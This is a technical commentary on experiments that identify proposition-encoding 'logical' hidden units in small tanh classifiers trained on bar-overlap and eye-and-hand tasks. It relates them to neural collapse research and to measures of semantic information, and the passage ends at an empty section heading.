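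The geometry of the task suggests another explanation, though this is an inference that does not appear in the paper. As the green bar slides towards the centre of the red one, the class changes from D to IO and then to II, so IO lies between the other two on a scale of overlap. A unit whose value switches only once along this scale can switch between D and IO, which makes it type D, or between IO and II, which makes it type II. It would have to switch twice to isolate IO. Waves rise and fall repeatedly, so units that combine them can do this more easily than units built from single steps.

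Engineers use the same arrangement on purpose when categories have an order, such as school grades. Cheng (2007), in *A Neural Network Approach to Ordinal Regression*, gave a network one output per category and trained each output to be 1 for its own category and every higher one. For three categories, the correct outputs are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first output is always 1, so only the other two distinguish the categories, and each divides the order at one point. Apart from a change of sign, the type D and type II units produce the same pattern for D, IO and II. Cheng imposed this pattern through the correct answers, whereas the bar networks learned it even though the cross-entropy treats the three classes as unordered.

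The single-cut explanation also fits the absence of Hand units in the eye-and-hand experiment. Belfiore and colleagues coded the classes as -1, 0 and +1, with Hand in the middle. The hidden units could separate Eye from Both, but none grouped Eye and Both against Hand. The order came from the output code in that experiment, whereas with the bars it comes from the images. Complexity cannot explain the missing Hand units, because Hand is as simple a proposition as Eye or Both. This favours the geometric explanation, though the two experiments also differ in their inputs and loss functions.

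The lack of biases gives a stricter reason why the last layer of the circular network has no IO units. Every unit in the layer before it is of type D or type II, and both types take opposite values for disjoint (D) and nested (II) images. If these units are fully saturated, replacing a disjoint image with a nested one reverses the sign of every value in that layer. With no bias added, any weighted sum of those values also changes sign, and so does its tanh. An IO unit would need the same value for both kinds of image, so the last layer cannot contain one.

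A bias would remove this obstacle. Adding one type D unit and one type II unit gives 0 for D, -2 for IO and 0 for II. Adding a constant of 1 changes these sums to +1, -1 and +1, so only IO is negative. Training the same network with biases would therefore be an easy way to test how much of the result depends on leaving them out. This argument does not explain why the earlier layer had no IO units, for which the single cut is still the more likely reason.

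### New lengths and swapped colours

To see how the network coped with unfamiliar images, Belfiore and colleagues changed the lengths, the colours, or both:

| Change from the training images | Errors |
|---|---|
| Lengths of 4 and 6 instead of 3 and 5, same colours | 12% |
| Same lengths, colours swapped | 12% |
| New lengths and swapped colours | 8% |

These rates are far above the 1% for familiar images. The first rate is about what we would expect from a network that had learned only to judge the distance between the bars' centres. Bars of lengths 4 and 6 are disjoint when their centres are at least 5 apart, but bars of lengths 3 and 5 are disjoint when their centres are at least 4 apart. A network that still used the limit of 5 would get every image with a distance between 4 and 5 wrong, which is about 11% of images on the circle and 10% on the line.

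But distance cannot be the whole explanation. Swapping the colours leaves the distance unchanged, so a network that used only distance would have made no additional errors on the second test and done no better on the third than on the first. Belfiore and colleagues suggest that the network performed worse when the new images broke correlations it had learned in training, but they do not explain why changing both features should be less harmful than changing one.

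During training, the green bar was the short one, and some units stayed near one end of their range whenever a point was green but not red. After the swap, when the red bar was the short one, the same units did this whenever a point was red but not green. In both cases, part of the short bar stuck out of the long one. Belfiore and colleagues concluded that these units tracked which bar was short and which was long, regardless of colour. In their view, the network seemed to have understood that inclusion depends on this difference.

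The colour test shows only that the units' propositions concern the arrangement of the bars more than their colours. A unit could pass it without comparing lengths, by responding only to the distance between the centres and staying at -1 unless the bars are nested. In training, a point that is green but not red means that the bars are not nested, and after the swap, a point that is red but not green means the same, so the unit is at -1 in both cases. The 12% of errors also means that colour still affected the network somewhere.

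### Two units for four classes

The researchers then made length and colour matter. On a line of 23 units, both bars could now be 2, 4, 6 or 8 units long, so either could contain the other. The network, which again had three hidden layers, had to distinguish four classes: D, IO, green inside red, and red inside green. It did as well on bars of length 3, 5 and 7 as on the training images, with an error rate of about 1%.

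Bars of equal length can coincide exactly, and at first the researchers included coincidence among the answers. The network failed to detect it, which they attributed to the small number of examples. When they repeated these images until coincidence was as frequent as the other situations, the accuracy became good but most of the logical behaviour disappeared, so they excluded coincidences.

Coincidence is another middle case. If two bars share a centre and the red one shrinks, the class changes from green inside red to coincidence and then to red inside green. A unit that switches only once as the relative length changes cannot isolate coincidence. The clean units in the four-class network therefore come from a task that omits coincidence, the most awkward class.

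The last hidden layer contained nine units of type D, five that separated nested bars of either kind from the rest, six for green inside red, and three for red inside green. There was again no IO unit. The two remaining units, numbers 1 and 25, divided the four classes differently.

Belfiore and colleagues first describe unit 1 separately for each order of lengths. If the red bar is longer, the unit is at -1 for D and at +1 otherwise. If the green bar is longer, the unit is at +1 for IO and at -1 otherwise. Since the longer bar cannot lie inside the shorter one, both cases fit a single description that does not mention length. The unit is at +1 for IO or green inside red, and at -1 for D or red inside green. Unit 25 behaves in the same way with the colours exchanged and the signs reversed.

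| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Green inside red | +1 | +1 |
| IO | +1 | -1 |
| D | -1 | +1 |
| Red inside green | -1 | -1 |

Each unit's value excludes two of the four classes, and the two values together always leave one. For instance, +1 on unit 1 excludes D and red inside green, and -1 on unit 25 excludes D and green inside red, so only IO remains. A single two-valued unit could not distinguish four classes. Two such units have four combinations, one for each class, so none is left over for a contradiction.

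The two units can also be described in terms of partial covering, though the paper does not do this. Unit 1 is at +1 exactly when the green bar covers part of the red bar but not all of it. Unit 25 is at -1 exactly when the red bar covers part of the green bar but not all of it. If both bars are partly covered, the class is IO, and if neither is, the class is D. If only the red bar is partly covered, the green bar must lie inside it, and vice versa.

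"Partly covered" is also a middle case, since it lies between "not covered" and "completely covered". Units 1 and 25 therefore isolate a middle case, which the single-cut explanation makes unlikely. Most units made a single cut, but a unit in a deep network can isolate the middle of a scale. Units 1 and 25 are equally hard to reconcile with the explanation by complexity, because "the green bar covers part of the red bar but not all of it" needs two quantifiers, just as IO does.

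According to the paper's abstract, the richer training enabled the network to deal directly with IO. The pair of units does so together, but neither unit identifies IO by itself, and such a pair appeared in only one network. The researchers trained another network on bars of lengths 3 and 5 that exchanged colours half the time. Its last layer had 13 units of type D, seven for nested bars of either kind, five for one particular kind of nesting, and none for IO. In a third network, the lengths varied but the red bar was always longer, and the last layer consisted of 15 units of type D and 10 of type II. One unit in the previous layer did respond to IO, excluding II at -1 and IO at +1, but it was noisy and depended partly on where the bars were.

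Belfiore and colleagues also consider it fundamental that every proposition they could attach to a unit belonged to the output algebra. No unit appeared for "red is longer than green", although one would have been useful because it would turn "one bar is inside the other" into a definite answer. They had meant the task to test logic with quantifiers, but they acknowledge that the results were of the same kind as with ordinary propositions.

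### A third bar

The final experiment added a blue bar of length 3 to half of the images, with another 55 sensors to detect it. The red and green bars now had fixed lengths of 6 and 5, on a line of 23 units. The six classes were D, IO and II for the red and green bars, each with or without the blue bar. The answer depended on whether the blue bar was present, but not on where it was. The researchers hoped eventually to build networks that could work out the properties of a new object by analogy, and they expected this to require a different architecture. The experiment does not test that ability, because the training included images with the blue bar and gave them their own answers.

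The network made very few errors. The last hidden layer had a more varied population than in the earlier experiments:

| What the unit separates | Number of units |
|---|---|
| Blue present or absent | 5 |
| D from the rest, with or without blue | 5 |
| II from the rest, with or without blue | 1 |
| D from the rest, only when blue is present | 4 |
| D from the rest, only when blue is absent | 2 |
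| II from the rest, only when blue is present | 4 |
| II from the rest, only when blue is absent | 2 |
| Mixed | 2 |

Belfiore and colleagues leave the reader to find the proofs that use the fewest of these units. Two units are not enough for six classes, because they have only four combinations of values. Three can be enough: a unit for blue, a unit that always separates D and the unit that always separates II. The layer contains 25 such groups.

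The mixed units, numbers 6 and 11, separate nested bars (II) from the rest when there is no blue bar, and disjoint bars (D) from the rest when there is one. According to the text, each unit is at +1 for those two classes and at -1 for the other four. Belfiore and colleagues also list the classes that remain possible for each value of each unit, and this list disagrees with the text, because three classes remain at +1 and three at -1. If its columns follow the order D, IO (partly overlapping), II, as the other units suggest, a mixed unit is at +1 for nested bars without blue, and for both nested and partly overlapping bars with blue.

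The version in the list is easier to explain. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is -3 for D, -1 for IO and +1 for II without a blue bar, and the blue bar adds 2. The sums become -1, +1 and +3, so the unit now switches between D and IO instead of between IO and II. The blue bar has only changed the amount of overlap at which the unit switches. If it added 4 instead, all three sums would be positive, and the unit would separate II from the rest only when blue was absent, like two of the other units in the layer. In the version in the text, greater overlap would have to raise the unit's value without blue and lower it with blue, which adding a constant to the sums cannot do.

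## Why hidden units become all-or-nothing

In the deeper bar networks, nearly every unit in the last hidden layer settled near -1 or +1 for each class. Belfiore and colleagues call this behaviour spontaneous, as their loss functions do not reward extreme values. Possible causes include the tanh function, the loss, the training procedure, the number of layers and the task.

### The gain

The gain is the constant that multiplies each weighted sum before the tanh. It is 4 in the eye-and-hand networks and 1 or 2 in the bar networks. Belfiore and colleagues used the gain to speed up training and make the values more discrete.

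A high gain can make a unit look all-or-nothing before it has learned anything. As an invented example, suppose that the weighted sums of an untrained unit follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Gain | Unit's value when the sum is 0.5 | Share of values beyond ±0.9 | Share of values beyond ±1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.3% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 14% | 73% |
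| 4 | 0.96 | 46% | 86% |

The last column matters because Belfiore and colleagues' program for detecting logical cells counts any value above 1/3 as belonging to the high end of the range and any value below −1/3 as belonging to the low end. At a gain of 2 or 4, most of the untrained unit's values would count as belonging to one end or the other.

But the gain can't explain why a unit is positive for all inputs of a class, because for given weights it never changes the sign of a sum. It can only push the unit's values close to -1 or +1 when their sign is already consistent.

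The gain doesn't affect which functions the network can compute, because multiplying the weights by the gain has the same effect. For example, a unit with weights of 0.3 and -0.2 and a gain of 4 computes the same function as a unit with weights of 1.2 and -0.8 and a gain of 1. This is a good reply to the objection that the gain builds in the all-or-nothing result.

The gain does affect how training starts and how fast it moves. If both networks start with weights of the same size, the one with a gain of 4 behaves as if its weights were four times as large. Each change to a weight also counts four times as much. Under plain gradient descent, the loss is also four times as sensitive to each weight, so the effective step is 16 times as large. Belfiore and colleagues used Adam, a training procedure that largely evens out step sizes, so their factor is closer to 4. Many sets of weights can solve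 these tasks, and the starting weights and step size can influence which set training finds.

### Neural collapse

Research on much larger networks provides an explanation that doesn't depend on the gain. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers with three network designs and seven sets of images. They kept training after the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly, a period they call the terminal phase.

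For each image, the values of the units in the last hidden layer define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Papyan and colleagues found four changes in this space as training continued, which they call neural collapse:

1. The points for images of the same class draw together until they almost coincide with the class average.
2. The class averages move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle.
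3. The readout weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the class with the nearest average.

The first change can be explained by the loss. Once the readout weights are fixed, the loss for an image depends only on its class and its activity in the last hidden layer, so the best activity is the same for every image of a class. Theorists often study an idealised network that can give each image any activity. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) reviews proofs that collapse is the best solution for such a network under both cross-entropy and squared error, as long as large weights are penalised.

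Real networks have to calculate the activity from the input, so results from the idealised model may not apply to them. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) partly closes this gap by proving that in a three-layer network, when the loss is small and training has nearly stopped changing the weights, the variation in activity within each class must also be small.

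A layer can collapse fully without its units becoming all-or-nothing. For example, a unit could be at 0.2 for Eye, -0.7 for Hand and 0.5 for Both. If the units have no limits on their values, rotating all the class averages and the readout weights together also leaves the outputs unchanged, and most of these rotations leave the units at intermediate values.

### From collapsed classes to the corners of a cube

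Tanh limits this freedom. Three tanh units can only produce points inside a cube that extends from -1 to +1 in each direction, and a larger layer's cube has more dimensions. At a corner, every unit is at one end of its range. The corners are the points farthest from the centre, so class averages that move as far apart as possible will tend to end up near them.

Cross-entropy pushes the units' values towards the ends of the tanh range. Suppose that a unit in a bar network has readout weights of 2 for D (disjoint), -1 for IO (partly overlapping) and -1 for II (nested). When the image is disjoint, raising the unit's value always lowers the loss, because the probability of the correct answer gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, so only the limit of tanh stops the rise. When the image is partly overlapping or nested, the same argument pushes the value towards -1, which makes this a type D unit.

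More generally, this pressure drives a unit to +1 for the class with the largest readout weight and to -1 for the class with the smallest. For a class whose weight lies between them, raising the unit's value improves the class's score relative to the class with the smallest weight but worsens it relative to the class with the largest, so the value can settle anywhere. Crossed units show this pattern. This argument is our own and doesn't account for changes in the readout weights during training.

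With squared error, by contrast, the pressure on a unit ends when the outputs match their targets. The eye-and-hand networks still developed saturated units with squared error, but they also had the higher gain. Belfiore and colleagues do not report a comparison that separates the effect of the loss from that of the gain.

We can check how well neural collapse describes the 2021 networks by looking at its second change. Three fully saturated units, one for each of Eye, Hand and Both, put the classes at the corners (1, -1, -1), (-1, 1, -1) and (-1, -1, 1). These corners form an equilateral triangle, as neural collapse predicts. If we treat their values as exactly -1 or +1, the seven fully saturated units in the eye-and-hand network with three hidden layers give a nearly equilateral triangle, with sides of about 4.5, 4.5 and 4.

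The bar network on the circle fits less well. Its last layer had 15 type D units and 10 type II units. Disjoint and nested images differ in all 25 values, while partly overlapping images differ from disjoint ones in 15 and from nested ones in 10. The triangle therefore has sides of about 10, 7.7 and 6.3 and is right-angled. The values within each class had collapsed, but the class averages were not equally far apart. One possible reason is that the three classes of bars differ greatly in frequency, whereas Papyan and colleagues used the same number of examples for each class. Another is that partial overlap lies between the other two classes.

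### Two values without tanh

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, produced two-valued units in a layer without tanh. They added a narrow linear layer to standard image classifiers, just before the readout, with 64 units for a 10-class task and 128 for a 100-class task. To the cross-entropy they added a penalty on the squared size of the layer's activity. The penalty started small and grew by 5% every epoch (one pass through the training images) until it was a hundred million times as large, which by our calculation took about 380 of the 800 epochs.

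The penalty pulls activity towards zero, while cross-entropy keeps the classes apart. Together, they shrank the points for each class almost to a single point. Each unit took one of two values, at roughly equal distances above and below zero. Several classes could share a value, but no class was split between the two. Apart from their scale, these units behave like fully saturated logical cells.

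Sbailò and Ghiringhelli tested this by fitting two bell curves to the values of each unit and dividing the distance between the peaks by their average width. They trained each design from five random starts:

| Network | Average distance, 10 classes | Smallest, 10 classes | Average distance, 100 classes | Smallest, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with the penalty | 19.8 | 11.5 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
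| Same layer without the penalty | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

With the penalty, even the least clear unit had two widely separated peaks. Without it, the peaks overlapped and the units were not two-valued. The networks without the penalty were still almost as accurate (94.5% versus 95.0% with 10 classes, and 76.8% versus 78.0% with 100), so a network can classify well without two-valued units in this layer.

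Sbailò and Ghiringhelli say they cannot explain why the classes ended up at the corners of a cube. They suggest that, in such a small space, the network can best avoid confusing the classes by separating them as far as possible along every dimension.

The loss alone seems unable to produce this result, because rotating the activity and the readout weights together changes neither the cross-entropy nor the penalty. The result may come from the optimizer, AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately and so treats the directions of individual units as special. This is our inference, and the experiments do not test it. It could also apply to the 2021 results, since Belfiore and colleagues used Adam, a close relative of AdamW.

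### Units with no upper limit

Most modern image classifiers use activation functions whose output is not bounded at both ends. The simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. A ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off, but it can output any positive number when it is on.

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* that training with cross-entropy can make the hidden activity of each class collapse onto a line, without any penalty on the weights. All inputs of a class then produce the same pattern across the hidden units, but some produce it more strongly than others. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and very small starting weights. Among other conditions, it requires unusually well-separated data, where any two inputs of the same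 class point in broadly similar directions and any two from different classes point away from each other.

The theorem also shows that the patterns for different classes are perpendicular and contain no negative values, so each unit is on for at most one class. When a unit is on, its value is graded. Training can therefore produce class-specific on-off behaviour without an upper limit on a unit's value, but the theorem gives no reason to expect units to take only two fixed values. Its proof also depends on small starting weights, and a high gain makes the effective starting weights larger.

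### When collapse happens, and in which layers

The 2021 networks may not have trained for long enough to collapse completely. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists the conditions under which a network can do so. One is that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of units in the layer, which the 2021 networks easily satisfy. Another is that training continues after the errors on the training examples have disappeared. Papyan and colleagues date the start of this terminal phase from 99.9% accuracy on most of their image sets. Belfiore and colleagues report error rates of about 1% even in their best networks, so the 2021 networks may never have reached it.

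Rupa measured the timing directly using the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them, which falls towards zero as a layer collapses. With cross-entropy alone, the ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, even though the network classified every training example correctly from epoch 10. Rupa therefore trained the networks with cross-entropy first and then switched to squared error. The ratio fell below 0.01 in deep ReLU networks, but levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08 in tanh networks and in networks with three or fewer hidden layers. Rupa ran each setting from at least three random starts.

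The tanh networks collapsed less completely, which is evidence against the simple explanation that tanh causes collapse. But their units could still look all-or-nothing. If a unit's class averages are at -1 and +1, a ratio of 0.05 corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.22 around each average, which leaves two clear groups.

Rupa also tested whether the scale of the activity has a lasting effect. Rupa multiplied the activity in the last hidden layer by 0.3 or by 3, then resumed training, and the activity's average size returned to the same value. An early advantage from a high gain might fade in the same way. But Rupa trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights, and Belfiore and colleagues mention no such penalty.

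Depth matters within a network as well as between networks. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022), a study of ReLU networks, describes each layer's activity as a string of on and off values. In the early layers, almost every training example has its own string, while in deeper layers most examples of a class share one. Similarly, units in the 2021 networks depended less on direction or position the closer they were to the output.

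Researchers have also found neural collapse in intermediate layers, according to *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026). An idealised model with many layers explains why this is the best solution for two classes, but theorists do not yet know whether it is the best for more. The same paper finds collapse in networks that learn to output numbers instead of classes, which is relevant to the eye-and-hand networks because they learned the coordinates of points.

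### What the task contributes

The two sets of tasks from 2021 differ in how much information the last hidden layer has to preserve. The eye-and-hand networks also had to output the movement's direction, so some units had to vary within a class and the layer could not collapse completely. The bar networks only had to output the class, so the whole layer could collapse. This may be why all the units in the last layer of the deepest circular network were fully saturated, compared with seven of 25 in the deepest eye-and-hand network.

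All-or-nothing units also suit tasks in which small changes to the input rarely change the answer, because the output of a saturated unit hardly changes in response. This insensitivity is a drawback when the network must detect whether two bars coincide exactly, because moving one bar by a single point changes the answer. The need to preserve small differences could explain why training on many coincidences destroyed most of the logical behaviour, though Belfiore and colleagues did not test this.

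### What "spontaneous" can mean

Papyan and colleagues also write that their structure "arises spontaneously". The word is accurate in both cases, in the sense that nobody chose a value for any hidden unit. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's two-valued units are less spontaneous because they depend on a strong penalty on their own layer's activity.

Belfiore and colleagues list three factors behind saturation: the data, the network together with its loss, and the observer's choice of propositions. The observer's choice matters because the same unit, with the same values, may count as saturated under one grouping of the inputs but not another. For example, an observer who groups the inputs by class may find that the unit is constant within each group, but one who groups them by direction may find that it varies.

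### Experiments that would separate the causes

Belfiore and colleagues leave the variability of their counts of saturated units to later work. The first step would be to train each network from many random starts, perhaps 50, and report how the counts vary. The networks are small enough to train on a laptop.

The next step would be to vary the gain, the starting weights and the step size independently. A network with a gain of 4 should train under Adam almost exactly like one with a gain of 1 if its starting weights and step size are a quarter as large. If the saturated units appear only with large starting weights or large steps, the gain is responsible for much of the result. If they appear at every setting after enough training, the gain mainly affects how soon they appear.

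Researchers could then test each gain with both loss functions, and replace tanh with ReLU or a linear layer. They should also compare Adam with plain gradient descent, whose steps do not favour the directions of individual units. A linear layer without a penalty should produce few two-valued units if it behaves like the one in Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's comparison.

In all of these experiments, the most useful measurement would be a histogram of each unit's activity before and after training, with a separate colour for each class. If the gain alone produces the extreme values, the histogram will have peaks at both ends before training, with the classes mixed together. If training produces them, the values will be spread across the range before training and form two peaks afterwards, with all or nearly all the inputs of a class in the same peak.

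## What it takes for a unit to encode a proposition

A unit that encodes a proposition about the class must take the same value for nearly all inputs of at least one class, and the opposite value for some other inputs. In the eye-and-hand experiment, Belfiore and colleagues sorted the units by looking at plots. They later wrote a program to detect logical cells.

### The 80% rule

For each unit and class, the program sorts the unit's responses to inputs of that class into three intervals: below -1/3, between -1/3 and 1/3, and above 1/3. If more than 80% of the responses fall in one interval, the program counts the unit as logical for that class. In all the paper's experiments, this was one of the outer intervals, which the program records as -1 or +1. When the responses fall in the opposite outer interval, the program treats the class as excluded.

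The outer intervals are wide. With a gain of 2, a weighted sum of only 0.17 takes a unit past 1/3. The rule therefore tests whether the unit stays on one side of zero for a class, rather than whether it saturates. A unit that outputs +1 for every input also passes, once for each class, although its value never rules anything out.

We can use Bayes' rule to measure how informative an exclusion is. To find the probability of a class given a unit's value, we multiply each class's share of the images by the probability that the class produces that value, then divide the product for the class in question by the sum of all the products. In our own example, 60% of images are disjoint (D), 30% partly overlapping (IO) and 10% nested (II). A unit should be at +1 for II and at -1 for the other two. It takes the correct value with a probability of either 95% or 80%, and otherwise takes the opposite value.

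| Reliability | Unit's value | Probability of D | Probability of IO | Probability of II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | -1 | 66% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 95% | +1 | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| 80% | -1 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| 80% | +1 | 46% | 23% | 31% |

At -1, the unit excludes II, and this holds up well at either reliability. At +1, it excludes D and IO, so an observer would conclude II. That conclusion is wrong about a third of the time at 95% reliability and more than half the time at 80%, where the most probable class is D, which the rule has excluded. This happens because nested images are so rare that even a small share of the many other images can outnumber them.

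Most of the units that Belfiore and colleagues report exceed the threshold. In networks with at least three hidden layers, for most units, around 95% of the responses to a class fall in the same interval. The paper's figures for units in the three-bar network are mostly 0.99 or 1, with a few around 0.95. We take these to be the shares of responses at each end, because the figures for a unit's two values usually add up to 1. Where they don't, the remaining responses presumably fell in the middle interval. Unit 8, for instance, has 0.95 at -1 and nothing at +1 for one class.

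This matters because a response at the opposite end excludes the correct class, while a response in the middle excludes nothing. Our example assumed that every failure was at the opposite end. If they had all been in the middle, +1 would always have meant II. A better rule would therefore directly limit the share of responses at the opposite end.

Belfiore and colleagues point out that several units of the same type can also help. In our example with 80% reliability, a second unit at +1 raises the probability of II from 31% to 64%, and a third raises it to 88%. But this assumes that the units fail independently. Units in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they are likely to fail on the same difficult images, such as those where the ends of the bars nearly meet.

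The clear division into two values may also be limited to simple tasks. When a network had to describe the complete arrangement of three bars, Belfiore and colleagues found that its units' values were less sharply separated and behaved more like probability estimates. They also mention, without describing, other experiments in which some units' values fell in the middle interval for certain classes.

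### Counting exclusions

To measure how informative a unit is, Belfiore and colleagues count the classes that its values exclude. They connect this measure to *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), by the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Claude Shannon had recently founded information theory by setting aside the meaning of messages, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted a measure that depended on what a sentence means.

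The range of a sentence is the set of possibilities in which it is true. Lastras, Trager and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* with the sentence "not X₁, or X₂". The propositions X₁ and X₂ can be true or false in four combinations, and the sentence is true in three of them. If the combinations have equal weight, the sentence has a logical probability p of 3/4.

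Carnap and Bar-Hillel derived two measures from this probability:

content = 1 - p

information = -log₂ p

The sentence's content is the share of possibilities it excludes, which is 1/4 here. Its information in bits is log₂(1/(1 - content)), which comes to 0.42. Wheeler and Natarajan (2022) give this formula in *Engineering Semantic Communication*, a survey of ways to transmit meaning efficiently.

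For three classes with equal weight, the measures are:

| What remains possible | Content | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All three classes | 0 | 0 |
| Two classes | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| One class | 2/3 | 1.58 |
| No class | 1 | infinite |

Each exclusion adds the same amount of content, but the second adds more information than the first because it halves the number of remaining classes. The last row, a contradiction, has the highest value on both measures although it is useless to an observer. To avoid this problem, Belfiore and colleagues prefer to consider only the combinations of values that real inputs produce.

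Equal weights ignore how often each class occurs. Wheeler and Natarajan describe this as the core of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's approach, which uses logical probabilities where Shannon used statistical ones. For the bars, a type D unit and a type II unit are equally valuable if we count exclusions. But if we use the shares of 60%, 30% and 10% again, a perfectly reliable type D unit provides 0.97 bits per image on average, while an equally reliable type II unit provides only 0.47.

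The paper's first score gives 1/4 for each class that a unit's value excludes. With three classes, a value that leaves two possible scores 1/4, and one that leaves a single class scores 1/2. A unit's score is the sum for its two values. The maximum is 3/4, because each class can be excluded at only one of the two values.

This score ignores how often the unit takes each value. The table below compares the score with the average content for four units from the eye-and-hand network with two hidden layers. We calculated the averages ourselves, assuming that the three classes are equally common and that a unit takes the values +1 and -1 equally often within any class where its value isn't constant.

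| Unit | Constant values | Paper's score | Average content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand -1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| 3 | Eye +1, Both +1 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| 5 | Eye +1, Hand -1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 21 | Hand +1, Eye -1, Both -1 | 3/4 | 4/9 |

Units 3 and 5 have the same score, but unit 5 excludes three times as much on average. Unit 3 scores 1/2 because it can identify a hand movement by itself, but it does so for only half of hand movements. For all other movements, it excludes nothing.

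Two units may exclude the same class, so the scores of individual units don't add up to the value of a group. Belfiore and colleagues therefore propose a measure for a whole layer. For each pattern of values that real inputs produce, they count the propositions that follow from the units' exclusions and divide by the number that follow from the correct answer. The layer's logical information is the lowest of these ratios.

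With three classes, if the answer is Hand, four members of the output algebra are true: "Hand", "Eye or Hand", "Hand or Both", and the always-true proposition. On our reading of the definition, if a layer's exclusions leave Hand and Both possible, the ratio is 2/4, because only the last two propositions follow. If the layer excludes nothing, the ratio is 1/4. The eye-and-hand network with two hidden layers and the classes coded on a line would get 1/2, because its units could always exclude at least one class but could not always identify a hand movement.

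This test is strict because it uses the lowest ratio. A layer that leaves two classes possible for one movement in a thousand gets the same score of 1/2 as a layer that does so for every movement. The measure is useful for checking whether a layer is always conclusive, but an average would be better for comparing layers that aren't.

### Many propositions for one unit

Every two-valued unit encodes some proposition in a trivial sense. It is at +1 for some set of inputs, and "this input belongs to that set" is a proposition, much like those of McCulloch and Pitts. But most sets of inputs have no short description, and there are far too many sets to examine. The bars on a circle of about 100 points give about 10,000 possible images, and the number of sets of these images has more than 3,000 digits.

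Experimenters therefore have to choose which propositions to look for. Belfiore and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to physics, where the result of an experiment depends on what the experimenter measures. The choice affects one of their main conclusions, that logical information increases with depth. They note that if the propositions may also refer to the direction of the movement, logical information is always at its maximum in the eye-and-hand network with the triangular code, even in the input layer. It increases with depth only if the observer restricts the propositions to the output algebra.

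Even among short descriptions, several can fit the same unit, and some of these are logically equivalent. For example, unit 1 in the four-class network is at +1 for "IO or green inside red", which is true of exactly the same images as "the green bar covers part of the red bar but not all of it". The first description uses only the output classes, while the second uses quantifiers. They have the same range and therefore the same content, so no recording of the unit's activity could support one over the other. This makes it hard to defend any claim that the unit itself works with quantifiers.

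Other descriptions agree only because the training images were limited. For example, "green" and "short" agreed until Belfiore and colleagues swapped the bars' colours. New images can rule out a description, but they can't show that the remaining one is the only one that fits.

An observer also needs to know a good deal about the experiment to read any of these propositions. Brette, in *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists overestimate the information in neural activity because they implicitly assume the nervous system has detailed knowledge of the experiment. An observer could make the same mistake here, because the network does not have the observer's table of responses.

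### Why the propositions belong to the output algebra

Belfiore and colleagues treat it as a fundamental result that all the propositions they found belong to the output algebra. For a fully saturated unit, however, this follows from the definition:

1. The unit has two values, and all inputs of the same class produce the same value.
2. The inputs that put the unit at +1 must therefore make up one or more whole classes.
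3. "The unit is at +1" is then equivalent to "the input belongs to one of these classes".
4. The output algebra contains every proposition of this kind, so it contains this one.

A similar argument applies to units that are constant for only some classes. Their exclusions have the form "not Eye" or "neither Eye nor Both", which also belong to the algebra. Once we know that a unit is constant within each class, we learn nothing more from finding that its proposition belongs to the output algebra.

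A remark about the three-bar network suggests that Belfiore and colleagues overlooked this. Seven units in its second hidden layer separated D from the rest in the same way with or without the blue bar. According to the paper, these units could have reversed their values when the blue bar appeared, but their propositions would then have fallen outside the algebra. The last claim is mistaken. A reversed unit might be at +1 for D without blue, IO with blue and II with blue, which are three of the six output classes, so the proposition "one of these three" is in the algebra.

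The units are constant within each class, which isn't automatic. In the network with four classes, Belfiore and colleagues examined the responses separately by which bar was longer. Leaving out bars of equal length, there are six kinds of image: D and IO with either bar longer, and the two kinds of nesting. A two-valued unit could divide these in 64 ways, but only 16 leave both D and IO undivided. So a unit could easily have split a class by length, but the paper reports none that did.

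The loss gives a reason to expect units in the last hidden layer to be constant within each class, as research on neural collapse suggests. Suppose a unit responds to which bar is longer. When red is longer, it adds 1 to the score for "green inside red" and subtracts 1 from the score for "red inside green". This helps when the bars are nested. But when they are disjoint, both answers are wrong, and the unit still changes their scores. The network turns scores into probabilities using their exponentials, so if both scores would otherwise be 0, the combined weight of these two wrong answers rises from 2 to e + 1/e, or about 3.1. Other units could cancel this effect, but a unit that is constant within each class avoids it.

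This reasoning does not apply directly to the previous layer, which passes its values to more tanh units. Of that layer's 50 units, Belfiore and colleagues counted 20 for D, 6 for nesting of either kind, 13 for green inside red, 7 for red inside green, and one that vaguely responded to IO. They found the other three hard to interpret. The absence of a clear unit for length is more informative here, because such a unit could have helped the next layer separate the two kinds of nesting.

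Ignoring the sign, the algebra contains seven ways to divide four classes into two groups. The last layer of the network with four classes contains six of them, missing only the division between IO and the rest. Apart from that missing unit, there is little evidence of selection among the possible divisions.

The three-bar network was more selective. Six classes can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, but its 25 units used only eight of them. Assigning each unit a division at random would produce about 17 different ones on average. Most of the eight have simple descriptions, such as "blue is present" or "the bars are disjoint". This is better evidence of structure in the layer than the fact that the propositions belong to the algebra.

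### Propositions outside the algebra

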